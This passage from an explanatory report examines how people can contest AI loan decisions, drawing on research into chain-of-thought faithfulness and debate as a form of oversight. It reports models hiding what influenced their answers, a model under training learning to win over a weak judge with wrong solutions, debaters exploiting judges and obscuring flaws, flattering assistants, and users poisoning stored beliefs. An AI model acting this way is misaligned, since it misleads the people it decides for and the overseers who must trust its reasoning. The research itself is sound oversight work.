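One objection is that organizations rarely specify their norms fully enough to settle a dispute. A bank may lend only to people in continuous employment without having decided whether parental leave interrupts it. Dignum and colleagues accept that an automated arbitrator would need a strict list of the arguments and evidence it allows. If the bank left employers' letters off that list, the applicant would lose without anyone considering her letter.

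They reply that people could also contest the list and the relative strength of two arguments. An applicant could also argue that the bank chose the wrong norm or misapplied it. Under this reply, the bank can't treat its list as beyond question, but the arbitrator still doesn't know how to rule when the norms don't cover a dispute. Someone with the authority to make policy has to decide those cases. A bank could let a program settle disputes that its norms clearly cover, send the rest to a person, and add that person's ruling to the norms so that the next applicant on parental leave could cite it.

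### What changes after a successful challenge

A successful challenge can lead to changes in four places:

- **The decision.** The bank grants this applicant the loan.
- **The stored data.** It relabels the gap in her file as parental leave with a continuing contract.
- **The rule.** It changes its definition of continuous employment.
- **The model.** It retrains or edits a system that has no written rule to change.

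One change often isn't enough. If the bank grants the applicant's loan but leaves her file alone, she may have to make the same challenge when she next applies. If the bank changes only her file, and its model can't use the new label, it will refuse her again.

Editing a model is the hardest option to carry out precisely. Leofante and colleagues describe FIND, a 2020 method for correcting programs that classify text. People see word clouds showing which words are associated with certain units in the neural network. They can switch off units that rely on the wrong words, and the developers then retrain the network without them. This can reduce bias, but it affects every text the program classifies, including those that nobody complained about.

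Dignum and colleagues link individual appeals to local changes and outside audits to global ones. That is a sensible starting point, but an appeal can also reveal a problem that affects many people. Whether a correction should apply to others depends on the ground for the challenge. If the bank recorded one payment incorrectly, only that borrower's file needs correcting, unless a software error caused the mistake and affected other files too. If a continuing contract makes parental leave irrelevant, it does so for everyone with such a contract. Adding a condition to the rule, as in the ArgEval example, would limit the correction to those people. The bank could also look for people it had already refused for the same reason, since many of them will never have complained.

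### When false corrections spread

The same mechanism can spread false corrections. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) describes a system that stores beliefs with confidence levels and lets users correct them. The paper acknowledges that a malicious user can rewrite any low-confidence belief without evidence. The system then stores the correction with a confidence of 0.85, so the falsehood may be harder to remove than the belief it replaced. Honest mistakes can spread too. Bui found that models sometimes copied a user's mistaken complaint into a later list of claims as though they had verified it.

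Suppose an applicant gets a loan by forging a letter from her employer that says her contract continues during leave. If the bank responds by adding an exception for people who can prove that their contracts continued, the forgery does little further damage, because the exception is still sound and the next applicant has to prove her own case. The forgery would do more damage if the bank recorded that everyone at that company keeps their contract during leave, or retrained its model on her case as an example of a good decision. Her false claim would then affect decisions about other people.

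A bank therefore has reason to demand stronger evidence before changing a rule or a model than before changing one decision. Reversing one decision by mistake might lead to a single bad loan, while a mistaken rule affects everyone it covers. But delaying a sound correction leaves other applicants wrongly refused. The bank could grant the first applicant's loan immediately and check the wider change against its past borrowers before adopting it.

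A system that accepts corrections should keep the records needed to undo them. The system in *Truth for Believable AI* logs every attempted revision, including the ones it rejects. A bank could also log the evidence behind each change and the later decisions that relied on that change. If it then discovered that a letter supporting a change was forged, it could find and review those decisions.

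## Chain of thought as something to contest

Unlike argument graphs, dialogue rules and written norms, chain of thought takes very little work to set up, because many language models already write out their reasoning before they answer. A bank that uses such a model to decide loans could show a refused applicant that text and invite her to object.

### The case for it

Suppose the bank's model wrote these steps about the applicant who took parental leave:

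1. Her record shows six months without work last year.
2. The bank lends only to people in continuous employment.
3. A six-month gap means that her employment was not continuous.
4. Her income would cover the repayments, but that doesn't make up for step 3.
5. The bank should refuse the loan.

She can read this without any training, and step 3 includes the link between the gap and the refusal that is missing from the words "career break". She can dispute that step with her employer's letter and accept the others. She can also see from step 4 that more evidence about her income probably won't help. Nobody had to choose an argument scheme or score the arguments. In Freedman and colleagues' tests, chain of thought was about as accurate as argument graphs, or more accurate.

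The steps in a model's chain of thought are useful to a user contesting its answer only if she can see them, they state what influenced the answer, and correcting one can change the answer.

### Does the text name what moved the answer?

Researchers often use a hint test to study whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

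Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow cues favoring a particular answer without mentioning them, while writing plausible reasons for that answer. Two years later, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

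Young gave the models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints written as text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. As a second measure, a program searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, Claude's judgment | Acknowledged the hint, second measure |
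|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

Across all 12 models, the rate was 69.7% by Claude's judgment and 82.6% by the second measure. The gap is widest for Qwen3.5-27B, probably because a keyword search counts a passing mention of the professor even if the model then gives other reasons for its answer. A passing mention could still help someone contest a decision, because they would know what to ask about.

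DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests this is partly because the new hints were more explicit, so neither figure is a fixed property of the model. Larger models weren't reliably more faithful.

The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of those attributed to a professor and 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Borrowers may therefore not be told when a postcode influenced a loan decision, because a postcode in a loan file looks much more like ordinary information than like a stolen answer key.

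Hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues found similar omissions in loan decisions (*Biases in the Blind Spot*, 2026). They had a language model suggest factors that might affect a decision, then created two versions of each application, one that emphasized the factor and one that removed or reduced it. A factor counted as hidden if it shifted decisions by more than chance could explain and the model making the decisions cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

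Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for the 2,500 loan applications was 3.7 percentage points higher when they included a sentence associating the applicant with a minority religion. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion. In one pair with identical finances, the refusal described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, while the approval described them as outweighed by creditworthiness. Someone who read only the refusal would have found nothing odd, because high debts are a normal reason to refuse a loan.

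Models sometimes mention such factors. In a hiring test from the same study, six of the seven models cited Spanish ability too often for it to count as hidden. The seventh, QwQ-32B, favored Spanish speakers but usually didn't give that as a reason.

An omission like this could waste all the work our applicant puts into her challenge. Suppose the five steps attribute the decision to her career break, but it depended mostly on her postcode. A language model can give different answers to the same file, so imagine the bank runs each version of her file 100 times.

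| Version of her file | Approvals out of 100 |
|---|---|
| As she submitted it | 10 |
| With her employer's letter | 12 |
| With the career break removed | 13 |
| With a different postcode | 78 |

Even if she refutes step 3 completely, she will almost certainly not get the loan. After reading her letter, the model might write that she has been back at work for too short a time, and she would then have to collect evidence about that. The last row shows what she should contest, especially if the postcode stands in for race, but nothing in the text gives her a reason to ask about it.

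### Does correcting a step change the answer?

Even if the model names the right reason, the applicant needs her correction to affect the result. Researchers test how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by changing that reasoning. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks.

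Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked for the cause of this variation. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, inserted an error into one step and deleted everything after it. The model then had to continue from there. It could carry on correctly without comment, notice the error and fix it, or follow the error to a wrong answer. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google:

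| Type of question | Accuracy without interference | Followed the error to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School math problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the errors in the math problems were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were wrong statements. So Jia and Mu swapped the error types. Wrong statements misled the model in only 6.5% of the math problems, while wrong numbers misled it in 64.5% of the arithmetic problems from the hard set. The difficulty of the task mattered more than the type of error.

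Jia and Mu conclude that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks and follow it on hard ones. The claim about easy tasks is slightly too strong, because a model that ignores an inserted error may still be relying on the correct steps before it. Ignoring a bad step is also what we want a model to do.

Our applicant wants to do the reverse of this experiment by replacing a wrong step with a right one. The results don't directly measure how often that would work, but they suggest a problem for the bank. If its model can decide the case without its chain of thought, her correction to step 3 may have no effect. If the model relies on the chain of thought, it may accept her correction, but it may accept a false one just as easily.

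*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Jia and Mu on school math, but it measured the effect of a corrupted step immediately, whereas Jia and Mu let the model keep writing, which gave it a chance to recover. Ye, Wong and colleagues measured how far a model favored the right answer over the next best one. When they corrupted a step and deleted the rest, this margin shrank by more than 96% for two small models.

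The answer can also be independent of the written reasoning. In the same study, Gemma 2 9B got 99% of a set of logic puzzles right, and its margin grew when Ye and colleagues corrupted its reasoning. They also found that steps in roughly the last 15% to 30% of a chain had little effect on the answer, or even a negative one. An applicant who contests the final steps, where the model states its conclusion most plainly, may therefore be contesting text that no longer matters to the answer.

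The applicant has to choose which step to attack, and the wording may not help her. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance by having the model continue many times from just before the step and from just after it:

importance = share of runs that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step

In one geometry problem, two sentences in the model's chain of thought looked equally important but had different effects. One raised the possibility of an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. A later one raised the possibility of an error in the coordinates of point A. The model then found an error there, and the share rose from 52% to 94%, which gives the step an importance of 0.42.

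Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. A model trained for this task came close to that score when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. This is encouraging because finding the decisive step matters most when the answer is wrong. However, at the start of a dispute, nobody knows whether the answer is wrong. The results also come from small models doing mathematics, and people might judge the steps differently.

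Sometimes no single step decides the answer. When one of these small models reasoned at length and got the answer wrong, the wrong answer became more likely gradually in 59% of cases and mostly in a single jump in 24%. A loan refusal could similarly build up from several slightly unfair remarks, none worth contesting alone.

The most encouraging finding about chain of thought is that it tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the task. Du and colleagues credit this finding to 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, and Jia and Mu's results on difficulty fit it well. A model that can't do a long calculation in one go has to write down intermediate results and then use them.

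In lending, this probably makes the model's figures more trustworthy than its judgments. If the model adds up 40 repayments from an applicant's bank statements, it likely used the total it wrote down, and correcting an entry should change that total. Judging whether the total is too high doesn't require a long calculation. In the example about religion, the debts stayed the same and only the model's judgment of them changed. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model needs its written reasoning, that reasoning can omit something else the model used.

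### What do users see?

A bank that uses a model from Anthropic, one of the largest American developers, can't show an applicant the model's full reasoning, because the bank doesn't receive it. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, they can get at most a summary written by a different model. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return this summary only if the developer asks for it. Newer models may also refuse requests to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer.

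OpenAI also keeps the raw reasoning of its models, including GPT-6.2, from developers and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini の思考* ("Gemini thinking") describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini 3 and 2.5 series, which return only the final output by default. Google calls its summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

If the applicant sees only a summary, she has to trust both that it matches the reasoning and that the reasoning matches what the model did. If the summary reduces the five steps to "the career break raised concerns about continuous employment", she may not realize that the model treated any six-month gap as an interruption. She could still dispute the refusal, but she would again have to guess the rule.

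She loses even more if the bank shows her only the model's final answer. A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Summaries may preserve more than answers do, because they are meant to describe the reasoning.

Developers hide the chain of thought partly because competitors could use it to train their own models. A bank that wants the full text can run an open-weight model instead and keep a copy of everything the model writes. The bank could then give a court or regulator the complete text, even if it sent the applicant a shorter version.

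### Editing the reasoning

Several research tools let users change a model's reasoning instead of just reading it. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) presents Hippo, which breaks a long chain of thought into short pieces arranged in a tree. Users can add, edit or delete a piece, or branch off from it, and then get a new answer based on the edited tree. The design in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) lets users give feedback on a single step and highlight the steps it depends on. Our applicant could use this to see that the refusal in step 5 depends on step 3.

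A third tool keeps a record of each change. In an example from *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026), a user asks for the "brother animal of a fox", and the model's reasoning includes the possibility that the question comes from a children's book. The user can annotate that passage, exclude reasoning she doesn't want and start a new branch. The new branch records what changed, who changed it and what the model received, and the original conversation stays as it was.

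That record would let a loan reviewer at the bank compare the two branches and ask the applicant to justify each edit. If the bank didn't require a justification, the applicant could change "her employment was not continuous" to "her employment was continuous" and get the loan without giving a reason, as with the sliders in argument graphs. The model might also ignore her edit, as Gemma ignored most of the errors in its math.

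These tools need access to the reasoning text and a model that will continue from an edited version. The large AI companies are making that harder. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that if a developer changes earlier messages in a conversation with Claude Fable 5.2, the system returns an error unless the developer agrees to drop the reasoning that followed. From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI similarly removes reasoning if someone edits what came before it. Both companies want to stop people from copying their models' abilities.

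The bank can still add the employer's letter as a new message, or correct the applicant's file and start again. Starting again may be better for her, since Huang and Zhang found that a model abandoned wrong answers less readily when those answers came with detailed reasoning.

### Getting models to report what influenced them

The simplest way to get fuller reasoning would be to ask for it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested this on 11 models. With an ordinary prompt, the models mentioned a misleading hint in 20.7% of trials. This figure includes trials where the hint didn't change the answer, so it isn't comparable with Young's. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

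When the prompt told the models to look for hints and report any they found, the rate rose to 100%, but accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. The models also seemed to report a hint in 68.2% of questions that had none. That figure may be too high, since the program looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and could have counted a reply like "I notice no hints". If the models did report hints that weren't there, the same instruction in a loan case could give an applicant a list of possible reasons that includes her postcode, whether or not it affected the decision.

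Hase and Potts (2026) tried training instead. Their method, which they describe in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewards reasoning that helps someone else predict what the model will do:

1. The model answers a question with a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and again without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer without it.
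3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly.
4. Training makes the faithful reasoning more likely and the unfaithful reasoning less likely.

They scored the results with a formula that penalizes both missed influences and false alarms:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers correctly cleared)

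A monitor that detects 81% of influenced answers and clears 64% of the others scores 72%, while one that flags every answer scores 0. Training with the new method raised the score by about 35 points. In one comparison, the new method gained 27 points, while an earlier method that trained models only to mention cues that had influenced them gained 5.

The gain was much smaller, only 2 points of accuracy, when the second model had to predict answers to other related questions, such as one that replaced "most" with "least". This test is closer to what a borrower needs, because nobody will have trained the bank's model on every factor that might have affected her. The training also didn't help with cues that argued against an answer, which is worrying for someone whose postcode may have counted against her.

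Hase and Potts didn't try to stop models from relying on cues, so a trained model may defer to the professor as much as before. In the loan case, a model that cited the applicant's postcode would still refuse her, but she would have grounds to contest the decision.

Other training focuses on the links between steps. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) work out which earlier steps logically support each later one and how much the model depends on them. Their training made the model's dependence match the logical support more closely, without making answers less accurate. This would make a tool that highlights dependencies more useful, because the links it showed would be ones the model relied on. They also found little connection between faithfulness and correctness, so even if a model predicts repayment well, the bank can't assume that its stated reasons are the real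 ones.

### The four requirements in a loan dispute

Leofante and colleagues' first requirement is that the system can explain its output or reasoning. Chain of thought gives the applicant a readable explanation, but the bank can't guarantee that it is accurate. This could be a legal problem in the EU, where the bank has to explain the procedure it "actually applied". Before sending her the five steps, the bank could remove the career break from her file and run the model again several times. If the model kept refusing her at the same rate, the bank would know that something else was enough for a refusal and that the chain of thought might have left it out.

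The applicant can give reasons against any step she sees in the chain of thought, including an assumption that a list of features would not show. To check for influences the chain of thought leaves out, she needs the right to test how changes she chooses affect the decision, as Huang and Grote propose.

Chain of thought has no procedure for interaction. If she replies in a chat, the model will probably answer, but it may give in to pressure or replace step 3 with a new reason. The bank could enter the steps in a commitment store as its own statements, so that it would have to answer for step 3 whatever the model wrote next.

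Redress is the hardest of the four to provide. Correcting step 3 can change this applicant's result, but the model will write new reasoning for the next person on parental leave and may make the same mistake. To prevent that, the bank could state in the model's standing instructions that parental leave with a continuing contract doesn't interrupt employment. It would then have to test the model on past applications from people who took such leave, since the model could repeat the instruction in its reasoning and still reject them.

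## Debate between models before a human judge

A refused applicant who reads a model's chain of thought has to spot its mistakes herself. Debate adds a second model to look for them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Developers would have a model debate copies of itself and use the judge's verdicts to train it.

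The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model's opponent will probably expose any false statement the model makes, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues leave the question of where the claim holds to experiments.

### From a large dispute to one fact

Suppose one model argues that the bank should refuse the applicant who took parental leave because she wasn't continuously employed. The other replies that her contract continued throughout. The first points out that the contract was fixed-term and ended in May, while she was on leave. The second answers that her employer renewed it in April and that the renewal is in her file. The judge now only has to check the file for the renewal.

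The judge never hears about her savings, her debts or most of the other arguments. That is acceptable if both models play well, because each chooses its strongest reply at every turn. If the first model had a better objection than the end of the contract, it should have raised that instead.

Debate can also settle sums that are too long for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues use a count of prime numbers as their example, but the same method works for bank records. Suppose one model gives $24,000 as the total debt repayments in the applicant's 1,024 transactions, and its opponent disputes the figure. The first model must then give separate totals for the first 512 transactions and the last 512. If the overall figure is false, at least one of these totals must be false too, so the opponent picks a half with a false total and the first model divides it again. After ten rounds, the dispute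 is about a single transaction, which the judge can look up.

In theory, debate lets a weak judge settle hard problems. A judge who can do only quick checks and hears from one model can settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If the same judge hears from two debaters who have unlimited ability and play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes NP and problems such as working out who should win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since they don't expect practical models to solve every such problem.

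The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two competing programs revealed a few pixels to a third, which had to identify the digit from only those pixels. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debaters using words can misdescribe the evidence, which these programs could not do because every pixel they revealed was accurate.

### Early tests with language models

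In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue over two possible answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The models could read the story but the human judges couldn't, so a tool marked which quotations came from the text. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had no help. They reached 78% with consultancy, in which they questioned a single model arguing for an assigned answer that was correct half the time.

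When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, because the added persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the truth more than its opponent. The judges became less accurate when a lone adviser became more persuasive.

The judges in that experiment mainly lacked information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks with models as judges. When only the debaters had a relevant text, judges did better with debate than answering alone, but no better than when they were given the text. On the other tasks, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and debate had little or no advantage over answering alone.

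A refused applicant's main problem is often that she can't see her own file. These results suggest that showing it to her may help more than having two models debate it.

### People as judges

Since then, researchers have tested debate on questions where people already have opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptical. Judges in the mainstream group abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of sessions with a debate.

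*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. The table shows how often human judges were right before and after each kind of help. For the study by Khan and colleagues, the "before" figure comes from people who answered without help.

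| Study | Subject | Debate | Lone adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judges couldn't read | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | Little-known science and technology | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate beat a lone adviser each time, but the gains in the newer experiments are smaller than in the one with hidden stories. In the last row, the debate group ended only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. It also started lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

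When Carro and colleagues combined judges' votes, weighting each by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss a debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. A bank that used debate to review refusals might therefore do better with several independent reviewers than with a committee.

Judges can also respond to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) took debates about who committed the crime in a detective story and rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or rely on facts the judge had heard early on. The evidence in the story stayed the same. Across 369 participants, the rewrites moved judgments an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and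 colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one model judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

### Models as judges

People can't judge every debate a developer needs for training, so models would have to judge most of them. Carro and colleagues found that debate works less reliably with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance.

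Whether debate helps may depend on whether the judge can learn anything from the critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing errors, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them.

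Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. They found that a single critique provided almost all of the benefit and that further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

Models may help a weak judge more if they don't have to oppose each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of models that disagreed on expert-level questions to look for the crux, the specific point their disagreement depended on. Either model could adopt the other's answer. Judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. But the method assumes that both models are trying to find the truth, and they can also agree on a wrong answer. A bank's model and an applicant's model could agree on the wrong decision in her case without anyone noticing.

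Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but most of these tests used models that had not been trained to debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and accuracy held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap.

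In early runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which they acknowledge can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A careful, unbiased judge can still fail if neither debater knows where an argument goes wrong. *Debate update*, a 2020 post by Barnes and Christiano, describes how this happened in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could break the argument for a false answer into many plausible steps, a few of them wrong, so that the honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

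Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns a number too large to factor in practice. The honest debater has a test that proves the number has prime factors smaller than itself. The dishonest one says that it has none below some value *X* and none above *X*, so it has none. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could see through this trick, but they found subtler versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

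In the dispute about bank transactions, the opponent could find the false total by adding up each half. Suppose instead that the bank's model defends a refusal with 1,000 small claims about how details of the applicant's file affect her chance of repaying, and one crucial claim is wrong. If nobody knows which one, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical to the judge, because nearly all the claims checked would be true in both.

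The debaters could write out their whole argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest model can always win with a manageable amount of computation. But if the debaters must write everything out in advance, they lose much of the advantage of narrowing a dispute to one point.

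*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still narrows the debate to smaller claims but changes the challenger's task. One model, the prover, divides its case into these claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover's case contains a flaw that neither model can find, the estimator can give its claims low probabilities, and the prover can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

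"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly change the conclusion.

Suppose the bank's case holds only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, the case is about 90% likely to hold. If each is 99% likely, that falls to 37%. This argument is unstable because no one can judge everyday claims precisely enough to tell 99.9% from 99%. Now suppose the applicant has five independent documents, any one of which would prove that her contract continued. If each is 80% likely to be genuine, the chance that at least one is genuine is 99.97%. If each is 70% likely, the chance is still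 99.8%.

If a true answer has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error, but in a loan dispute it helps the applicant only if the bank has to prove that its refusal is right. If the applicant has to prove that she deserves the loan, she can lose even when she does deserve it.

The method also relies on people to judge the smallest claims correctly. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

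### How a debate differs from an appeal

A debate resembles a procedure for contesting decisions in that it has a challenger, grounds and a verdict, but the challenger is a model trained to win, with nothing at stake in the loan. The human judge chooses between the models' arguments without having to supply any grounds. In Liu and colleagues' debates, for example, both sides could use only the facts in the story. The applicant's best ground is a letter from her employer, which no model can cite until she sends it in.

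Debate may also happen only during training, since Irving and colleagues point out that trained models can give their answers without debating. Even if thousands of debates had made the bank's model more accurate, a refused applicant would still have no way to challenge her refusal. Of Leofante and colleagues' four requirements, debate most clearly lacks redress, because a judge's verdict can reward a model for a better answer in the future but can't grant the applicant her loan.

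The rule against changing arguments is also wrong for an applicant. In the original proposal, a debater that drops its argument for a better one should lose, because a well-trained model would have started with the better one. Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. An applicant might begin by defending her savings, discover from the bank's reply that her parental leave was the problem, and need to argue about that instead.

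### An AI advocate for the applicant

A debate could become part of an appeal if one of the models argued for the applicant. An AI advocate could review her file and the bank's rules, prompt her for anything missing, and turn her answers into grounds for appeal. It could identify that the bank treats sick leave differently from parental leave, or test whether a different postcode would have changed the decision. Few applicants would think of either, and human advocates are too expensive for most small disputes.

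Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that an advocate would help most if it were better than the bank's reviewer at finding errors and if the reviewer checked its objections. One well-written critique might be enough, in which case providing an advocate would take fewer resources than a full debate.

The main objection is that an advocate could persuade people without being right. If it argued alone before a loan officer, it would be like the lone advisers in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy fell as the advisers became more persuasive. Having the bank reply would restore the opposition that made debate work better than a lone adviser. But the advocate could still benefit from the kinds of rhetoric Liu and colleagues tested, and a weak case might succeed because it sounded professional.

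It could also mislead the applicant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When participants found out after each conversation whether they were right, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, and the accurate one 38%.

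An applicant gets no such feedback while preparing her challenge. If her advocate tells her to argue about her savings and she loses, she may never learn that she would have won by arguing about the letter. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, so she should be wary of an advocate that keeps telling her how strong her case is.

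Some precautions from the debate experiments would carry over. The bank could limit the length of submissions, as Kenton and colleagues did in training, and use a tool like Khan and colleagues' to mark quotations that match a document in the file. Developers could reward an advocate for giving grounds that hold up when checked, rather than for winning. The applicant should also approve anything the advocate concedes, since a concession in a commitment store would bind her. These measures wouldn't stop an advocate from leaving out inconvenient facts, so the reviewer would still need to hear from the bank.

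### Letting users take part

Khan and colleagues tested an interactive version of debate in which human judges could comment after each round or question either debater, and Rahman and colleagues' judges could do the same. Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from judges' questions in preliminary tests, but their judges were models.

Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two other models, each assigned to argue for one of the answers. Participants' accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1% during the discussion, a change small enough to be due to chance. They could state their own reasons, but the question they were judging still didn't affect them.

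A technique from Barnes and Christiano would be more useful to someone contesting a decision. They save a copy of a debater when it makes a claim, to stop the debater from reinterpreting vague statements later. The opponent can then question this copy, which has no information about the rest of the debate. If the bank saved a copy of its model when it refused the applicant, she or her advocate could ask the copy what it had meant by "continuous employment". Its answers couldn't be tailored to objections she raised after the refusal.

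*Elenchus* (2026) describes a system in which the person instead puts forward a position of her own, and a language model acts as her opponent, raising connections she may not have considered. She decides which inferences hold, and the system records how the dialogue led to the result. The system is meant to build a store of knowledge, but an applicant could use a similar one to test her argument before sending it to the bank. The dialogue might raise the question of whether a continuing contract counts as employment if nobody was paying her, and she could look for her payslips before a loan officer asked the same thing.

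## Whether people can use what they are given

A loan applicant can have a clear explanation, strong grounds for appeal and a bank willing to reconsider, and still not get the loan because she doesn't notice the mistake or doesn't appeal. Researchers can test whether explanations and appeals help people by measuring whether they feel fairly treated, understand the decision and find real errors, and whether anyone corrects those errors.

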